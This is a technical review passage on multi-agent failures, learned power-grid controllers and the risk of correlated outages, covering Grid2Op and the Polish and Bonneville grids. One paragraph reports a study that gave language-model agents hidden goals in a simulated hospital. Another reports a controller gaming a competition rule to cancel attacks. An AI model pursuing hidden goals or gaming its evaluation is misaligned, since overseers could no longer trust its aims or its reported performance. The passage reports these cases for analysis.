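An attacker can also make agents fail together without controlling their actions. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters what agents observe so that they disagree, for example about which enemy is weakest. Two soldiers who make different mistakes split their fire, whereas they would still attack the same enemy if they made the same mistake. The damage therefore depends on how the errors combine as well as on which agents make them.

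*Colosseum* (2026) gave hidden goals to several language models in a simulated hospital team and found that groups including the agent that allocates resources achieved those goals more reliably than groups of department agents alone. This may only mean that the resource agent is powerful by itself. To show that the combination matters, the experiment would also need to give the hidden goals to one agent at a time.

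### Learned grid operators

Researchers have also trained agents to run simulated power grids. Most use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE, and its competition series, Learning to Run a Power Network. The common test grid has 118 substations and 186 lines. An agent must keep it running for a week, or 2,016 five-minute steps.

The agent's cheapest action is to rearrange a substation. Each substation has two busbars, and power flows only between equipment on the same one. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the paths power can take without changing any generator's output.

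*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) introduced an opponent that disconnects lines, so that agents would learn to survive single outages without having to simulate each one during operation. In the 2020 competition, according to *Learning to Run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the opponent cut one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The organisers kept to one line at a time the next year so that the attacks would not be too aggressive, according to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021).

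As in the earlier redispatch example, a single outage can cause damage in combination with the agent's response. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 150 MW, supply a substation that feeds two towns of 60 MW each. An outage elsewhere overloads a third line, and the agent relieves it by splitting the substation so that each line feeds one town. Either line could have supplied both towns before the split, but now losing either one cuts off a town. A test of the switching action with all other lines in service would miss this risk.

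### Forty thousand failures

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, studied how three such agents fail. They ran each agent ten times on each of 1,662 weekly scenarios and recorded 39,635 failures. An agent that did nothing failed in 99% of its runs. A learned agent failed in 70%, and a version that also searched for robust grid layouts failed in 69%.

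They described each failure by 13 measurements, such as the number of disconnected lines, and grouped similar failures into five clusters. The table shows what share of each agent's failures fell into each cluster.

| Main feature of the cluster | Does nothing | Learned agent | Learned agent with layout search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rearranged substations | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Many disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
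| Lower demand | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Higher flows on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Higher generator output | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The learned agents mostly avoided failures with many disconnected lines, but most of their failures came after they had rearranged many substations. This fits the idea that an agent's actions can leave the grid exposed to the next outage, but doesn't prove it. The first cluster also includes 1,573 failures of the agent that never rearranges anything, so a failure in that cluster was not necessarily caused by switching. Failures in this cluster happened latest, when an active agent would have made more changes anyway.

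One line accounted for 4,057 of the failures, about a tenth. Whenever the opponent cut it, a cascade followed in fewer than three steps, regardless of what the agent did. A single-outage test would have found this line, so these failures show a flaw in the test grid rather than a dangerous combination.

Lehna and colleagues also trained models to predict failure from the state of the grid. The best one was 87% accurate at telling states that led to failure within 25 minutes from safe ones, and it was equally accurate on scenarios from a separate dataset. But half of the test cases were failures, and on a grid that fails much less often, most of its warnings would be false alarms, as with the cascade predictors described earlier. Its predictions were also least certain 25 minutes ahead, when an operator would have the most time to act.

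### Later grid agents

One remedy is to check each action against possible next outages before taking it. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recommend substation changes, then simulated its ten best recommendations with each single line out, except the line that always causes a cascade. Each simulation paired one action with one outage, and the agent chose the action with the lowest worst-case loading.

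The check raised the average competition score from 43.8 to 44.4 and the median survival time from 1,293 to 1,299 steps. The scores had a standard deviation of more than 3 points across 20 repetitions, so the score gain could easily be chance. Hassouna and colleagues report significance tests against several other agents but not against the same agent without the check.

Another option is to train agents to switch less. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) rewarded agents for limiting line loading, making fewer changes, and staying close to the original layout. These agents coped better with random line outages than agents trained only to limit line loading.

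Researchers have also trained agents against stronger opponents. *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes how Pan and colleagues trained an adversary to find the most damaging line disconnections, then made a competition-winning agent more resilient by retraining it against that adversary. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), agents that trained with an opponent earned less reward, but their results varied less between training runs. This consistency does not show that the agents would withstand a different opponent.

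Reinforcement learning alone has often done badly at controlling power grids. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, completed none of their test episodes on a 14-bus grid with an opponent and survived less than 5% of the steps. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning also needs hand-written rules based on knowledge of the grid.

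Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, went further and left out learned decisions. Their controller proposes actions using power flow formulas and optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test of a 2026 competition. They had tried three learned components. One that proposed extra actions gave no detectable gain, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written formula, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before.

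The controller also exploited a competition rule. The opponent acts separately in three regions and cancels an attack if any line on its target list for that region is already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 practice weeks, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. On a real grid, disconnecting these lines would not prevent outages caused by lightning, and it would remove three lines that might be needed as backups.

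The 679 weeks completed without this trick are better evidence of how the controller handles outages, but they contain few double outages. The opponent made about three attacks a week, and its outages are meant to last two hours on average. If attacks in different regions are independent, they would put two lines out at the same time for only about five minutes a week, so a controller could complete most weeks without facing a dangerous pair of outages.

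### From benchmarks to physical control

The attackers in these StarCraft games choose the worst possible actions, whereas a broken drone is more likely to stop or drift, so a 93% win rate under attack does not mean that a drone team would survive 93% of its faults. The most dangerous pair may also differ, because a drone that does great damage when hostile may hardly matter when it stops. The search methods can still be useful on a real team, but the tester would have to repeat the search with realistic faults in a simulator of that team, then try the worst pairs on the drones themselves.

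The grid benchmark is closer to its real counterpart because it uses AC power flows and realistic demand. But each step lasts five minutes, much longer than the Iberian collapse took, so an agent trained on it never has to deal with generators falling out of step or a rapid rise in voltage. The benchmark is also too strict. An episode ends when any customer loses supply, and the agent, unlike real operators, can't disconnect a small load to save the rest of the grid.

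The agents are also hard to compare. *RL2Grid* (2025) notes that competitors gave their agents different information and different, very limited sets of actions, often without explaining why. Hassouna and colleagues intend their system only to recommend actions to human operators, who would make the final decision.

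## Estimating how likely the dangerous combinations are

A benchmark's designers choose how often its opponent cuts a line, but on a real grid someone has to estimate how often two particular components will fail together. Combining such estimates with a list of failing sets gives a risk figure, which is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities.

### From a list to a risk figure

Rezaei and colleagues calculated the risk of large blackouts, meaning those that cut off at least 5% of the load, from the failing sets that Random Chemistry had found on the Polish model. For pairs, the formula is

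risk = (estimated number of failing pairs ÷ number found) × sum over the pairs found of (blackout size × probability that both branches are out)

They made the same calculation for triples and added the two results.

They assumed that each branch fails about once a year and takes an hour to repair, so the probability that it is out is 1/8,760, or about 0.000114. The probability that two independent branches are out together is then 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The risk is the average blackout size over random draws of which branches are out. Clarfeld and colleagues report a median blackout of 7,624 MW from a failing pair on this grid, so a typical pair adds about 0.1 kW to the risk and 540 pairs add about 54 kW. The full calculation, in which failure rates differ between branches, gave 50.5 kW. One blackout of 5,050 MW in every 100,000 draws would give the same figure.

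The first factor in the formula corrects for sets that the search missed. It is 1 for pairs, because the search found them all, and about 1.7 for triples, because it found about 60% of the estimated total. The correction assumes that the missing triples are as risky on average as the known ones, although Random Chemistry tends to miss sets that contain the most common branches. An error in this assumption would have little effect on the total, because minimal failing triples contribute less than 1% of the calculated risk.

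The sum also covers larger sets. The probability that lines A and B are both out includes the cases in which C or D is out too, so those cases don't need separate simulations. This works if the extra outage doesn't change the size of the blackout, and the earlier test of third outages showed that it usually has little effect. Rezaei and colleagues calculated that the assumption made the total risk only 0.6% too high. The sum also counts some triples twice, for example lines 1, 2 and 3 if both 1 and 2 and 1 and 3 are failing pairs. This affected 1.4% of the triples that contain a failing pair.

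### A check against random simulation

Monte Carlo simulation estimates the same risk without these shortcuts. In each draw, the program takes branches out at random, using each branch's assumed outage probability, and simulates the result. It then averages the blackout sizes over many draws. This method is slow because only about one pair in 7,800 causes a large blackout. The table shows the two estimates in kilowatts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

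| Simulations | Monte Carlo | Random Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 53.03 (44.54 to 62.84) | 50.25 (50.07 to 50.36) |
| 20 million | 50.32 (48.34 to 52.29) | 50.48 (50.46 to 50.49) |

The close agreement suggests that the shortcuts do little harm. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that their method is at least 100 times faster. But its confidence intervals are too narrow, since the two in the table don't overlap. The estimate changed because the estimated number of triples changed. Both methods also used the same simulator and outage probabilities, so the comparison can't reveal errors in the simulator or the probabilities.

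### How much one line contributes

The same list shows how much the risk depends on each line:

sensitivity to line i = sum over failing sets containing i of (blackout size × probability that the other branches in the set are out)

Multiplying this by the line's own outage probability gives the risk that would disappear if the line never failed. For branch 96 of the Polish model, that risk is 141,000 kW × 0.000106, or about 15 kW, which is 29% of the total.

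Rezaei and colleagues then halved the outage probabilities of the three branches with the highest sensitivities, and the estimated risk fell by 33%. Halving one branch's probability halves the risk from every failing pair that contains it, and the risk from a pair with two of the three branches falls by three quarters. Pairs with at least one of these branches must therefore have accounted for between 44% and 66% of the risk.

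A utility could lower these probabilities by trimming trees more often or improving its relays. Rezaei and colleagues had no failure rates for the Polish lines, so they assigned them at random, with the same average and spread as in the RTS-96 test grid. The result shows how concentrated the risk can be, but a planner in Poland would need the real rates to know which lines to improve.

### Why risk can fall as demand rises

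On the Polish model, the risk and the number of failing pairs both fell at the highest levels of demand, where the dispatch used more local generation. On RTS-96, the risk of very large blackouts peaked at about 70% of normal demand, because the cheapest generators were far from most customers and the dispatch loaded the long-distance lines close to their limits. The total flow on the most sensitive 5% of branches rose and fell much as the risk did.

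To test this explanation on RTS-96, Rezaei and colleagues took the dispatch for the highest demand and scaled all generation and load down together. The risk was then much lower and rose steadily with demand. The earlier fall in risk therefore came from the choice of generators, and avoiding the peak in risk at moderate demand would require running more expensive ones. On the Polish model, risk fell most sharply above 110% of the base demand, where the operator also had to disconnect a little load in advance to keep the grid N-1 secure.

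### What independence leaves out

All these figures assume that branches fail independently. Suppose two lines each fail with a probability of 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is one in a million. If a shared cause, such as a fire beneath both lines, accounts for 0.0001 of each line's 0.001, the probability that both fail is slightly more than 0.0001, about a hundred times higher. Each line still fails as often as before, so a planner who looked at each line's record separately would see no difference.

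The error grows with the size of the set. Three independent lines with the same failure probability would all fail together once in a billion trials. If the fire takes out all three, they fail together about once in 10,000 trials, which is 100,000 times as often.

One way to account for a shared cause is to calculate the risk separately for each event that could make several components fail. In *Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems*, Sundar, Coffrin and colleagues (2017) argue that it is reasonable to treat the individual failures as independent once the event is fixed, for example as a particular hurricane. Suppose a storm has a 1% chance of occurring, and each of two lines has a 10% chance of failing in it and never fails otherwise. Each line's overall probability of failure is 0.001, but the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001. A planner who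 multiplied the two overall probabilities would get 0.000001, which is again wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Correlated outages on the Polish grid

Clarfeld and colleagues instead made nearby branches more likely to fail together without naming a cause. Their model gives each branch a random number from a bell curve, and the branch fails when its number is below zero. The width of the curve sets the branch's outage probability, which was the same for every branch. The numbers for two branches are correlated according to the distance between them:

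correlation = maximum correlation × e^(−distance ÷ L)

L controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With a maximum correlation of 0.15 and an L of 300 km, branches 300 km apart have a correlation of 0.055. Statisticians call this construction a Gaussian copula.

Because outages are rare, even a correlation of 0.15 makes joint outages much more likely. With the outage probability that Clarfeld and colleagues used, two parallel lines are about eight times as likely to be out together as they would be if their outages were independent. For branches 76 km apart, the median distance in a failing pair, the factor is still about five. The table shows the estimated risk on the Polish model as a multiple of the risk with independent outages.

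| Maximum correlation | L = 100 km | L = 200 km | L = 300 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The paper calls the highest figure a 582% increase, but 5.8 times the original risk is an increase of 482%.

The risk rises so much because the branches in failing pairs lie much closer together than those in harmless pairs. The distances on the Polish grid are partly invented because the real locations are not public. Clarfeld and colleagues drew a map from the way the branches connect and scaled it to the size of Poland. On their synthetic western US network, which has a more realistic layout, the strongest correlation made the risk 4.3 to 4.6 times as high.

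Correlation between outages also makes larger sets of failures more important. Including it raised the share of risk from minimal failing triples from under 1% to about 9% on the Polish model, and from 3–5% to 16–24% on the western US network. The number of triples that a search has missed therefore matters much more when outages are correlated than when they are independent.

Correlation can also change the order of the most important lines. Clarfeld, Eppstein and colleagues ranked the Polish branches by sensitivity with and without correlation in *Assessing Risk from Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Failures*, an earlier study limited to pairs. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.95 overall (1 means the same order), but only 0.76 for the ten most sensitive branches. A planner who can afford to improve only three lines might therefore choose different ones after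 accounting for correlation.

### Which lines fail together in utility records

The correlations in these studies are assumptions. Zhou, Dobson and Wang (2022), in *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs*, analysed 14 years of Bonneville records to see which lines actually fail together. They looked at groups of lines that went out in the same minute at the start of a cascade, and they counted these first outages as a cascade even if no others followed. They then compared these groups with those expected if every set of the same number of lines were equally likely to go out.

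| Pattern | Share of observed pairs or triples | Share if all sets were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of lines that share a bus | 81% | 1.5% |
| Three lines that meet at one bus | 58% | 0.02% |
| Two lines that share a bus, and a separate third line | 24% | 4.4% |
| Three lines in a row | 14% | 0.03% |
| Three lines in a triangle | 2.4% | under 0.001% |

The records contained 392 pairs but only 127 triples, and the triangle's share comes from three events. Lines that share a bus can fail together when the substation has a fault or a circuit breaker fails to open.

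These patterns strongly affect risk estimates. In the model Zhou and colleagues fitted to the records, a particular pair that shares a bus is about a thousand times as likely to fail together as a particular pair five steps apart. The distant pair would have to cut off about a thousand times as much load to contribute the same risk.

The records also suggest that the strongest correlation Clarfeld and colleagues tried in the Polish study is too weak for immediate neighbours. In Dobson and colleagues' simplest model, any single line outage has a 7% chance of causing an adjacent line to go out too. A Bonneville line shares a bus with about eight others on average, so the chance for a particular neighbour is about 0.9%. With the Polish study's strongest correlation, the chance that a parallel line is also out is about 0.08%. The comparison is rough because the 0.9% is for outages that begin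 in the same minute, while the 0.08% is for lines that are out at the same time.

Large groups are also more common than simple extrapolation suggests. In the curve that Dobson and colleagues fitted to the Bonneville data, single outages are about 17 times as common as groups of two lines. If each additional line made a group 17 times less common, about one group in 5,300 would contain four lines. The fitted curve gives about one in 310.

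### Better contingency lists

Zhou and colleagues used the patterns to choose which contingencies to simulate. Their program picks the number of lines, then a pattern, then the distance between the lines if the pattern has separate parts, and finally a place on the network. It bases every choice except the last on the frequencies in the records. A list of 10,000 contingencies chosen this way included 82% of the multiple outages that occurred in the next five years, compared with 10% for a random list of the same size.

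A simpler list contains every pair of lines that share a bus and every three that meet at one bus or form a triangle. On the Bonneville network, this list has 6,831 contingencies and covers 78% of the later multiple outages. At one second each, simulating them would take less than two hours, while simulating every pair and triple would take more than nine months. On records from New York, 10,000 sampled contingencies covered 74% of the multiple outages in the following two years.

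Coverage measures how often outages occur, but not how much damage they do. Many of the listed sets may be harmless, and the missing 22% could include some of the most damaging ones. To address this, a planner can simulate the listed sets, search separately for failing sets of any pattern, and then use the records to estimate how likely each failing set is. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) similarly trains a controller by combining the common patterns with random sets of outages.

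Few records exist for the largest groups, so Dobson and colleagues built a generator that starts with one outage and adds neighbouring lines at random. It can produce large groups in places where none has yet occurred, but they had to assume that outages spread the same way throughout the network. A statistical test distinguished the generator's output from the real records in only 3% of trials for Bonneville, but in 31% for New York.

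Researchers studying other grids often lack such records. Clarfeld and colleagues note that NERC's outage database is generally closed to researchers. For lack of data, *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* assumes that line faults are independent of the weather.

### Expected loss or worst outcome

A planner with a limited budget has to decide which dangerous combinations to deal with first. Ranking them by expected loss, which is probability times damage, directs spending to where it prevents the most lost load on average. Expected loss is still a common measure of risk, and *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) uses it for a cascading risk index. Ranking by damage alone in effect treats two distant lines as just as likely to fail together as two lines on the same towers.

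The case for ranking by damage is that the probabilities may be too uncertain to use. Suppose losing pair X cuts off 5,000 MW, with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000, and losing pair Y cuts off 500 MW, with a probability between 1 and 2 in 100,000. The expected loss is then between 0.05 and 50 kW for X and between 5 and 10 kW for Y, so the ranking depends on where the true probabilities fall within those ranges. The fire and storm examples show that assuming independence can easily cause a hundredfold error.

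The average damage can also be hard to estimate. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found that large blackouts on the North American grid become about ten times rarer each time the minimum size counted increases tenfold. At that rate, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 MW contribute as much to the average as those of 100 to 1,000 MW, so leaving out the rarest events could seriously distort the estimate.

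The problem was worse in the local networks studied in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025). At one of five US utilities, events above ten times a given cost were only 5.6 times as rare as events above that cost. With 384 large events on record, the estimated average cost of a large event had a standard error of about 105%, under one assumption about costs beyond the largest observed. Ahmad and Dobson therefore recommend averaging the logarithm of the cost, because that average had a standard error of about 3%. They also warn against conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which planners often use to give more weight to disasters. The Polish estimate has a firmer upper limit because a simulated blackout can't exceed the total load, whereas the cost of a real blackout also depends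 on how long it lasts.

Ranking by damage can waste money. *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion* (2026) reports the common criticism that planning for the worst case leads to overinvestment, because the failures it combines might never occur together. One compromise is distributionally robust optimisation, which calculates expected losses using the least favourable probabilities within a plausible range. *Distributionally Robust Distribution Network Configuration Under Random Contingency* (2018) applies it to the layout of a local network. In the example, pair X would have an expected loss of 50 kW and pair Y 10 kW, so X would rank first. If the planner lowered the upper limit on X's probability to 1 in a million, X's expected loss would fall to 5 kW and Y would rank first.

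The choice between measuring the worst case and measuring risk matters less when both favour the same upgrade. *Same worst case, different risk* (2026) studied sudden disturbances on two grid models and tried adding damping to one generator at a time. The generator that most improved the worst case also reduced the risk most. On one grid, doubling that generator's damping improved the worst-case measure by only 6%, while it cut the share of disturbances that caused a failure by about a sixth, from 30% to 25%.

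A deliberate attack is different, because the attacker chooses which lines fail. Two distant lines that would almost never fail together by chance could be the most attractive target, so past frequencies are little help. Ranking combinations by damage makes more sense here, provided the planner considers only what attackers could realistically reach, as Salmeron and colleagues did. Zhou and colleagues recommend separate contingency lists for terrorism and war. They expect some overlap with the ordinary lists, because an attack on one substation can disconnect several lines that meet there. In the 2013 attack on California's Metcalf substation, which Clarfeld and colleagues cite, gunmen hit 17 transformers.

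To include attacks in the expected loss, a planner would have to guess their probability, which nobody can estimate well, and that guess could easily dominate the total. Assuming a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that cuts off 5,000 MW would add 50 kW, about as much as all the accidental failing sets on the Polish model together. Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance would add a hundred times as much.
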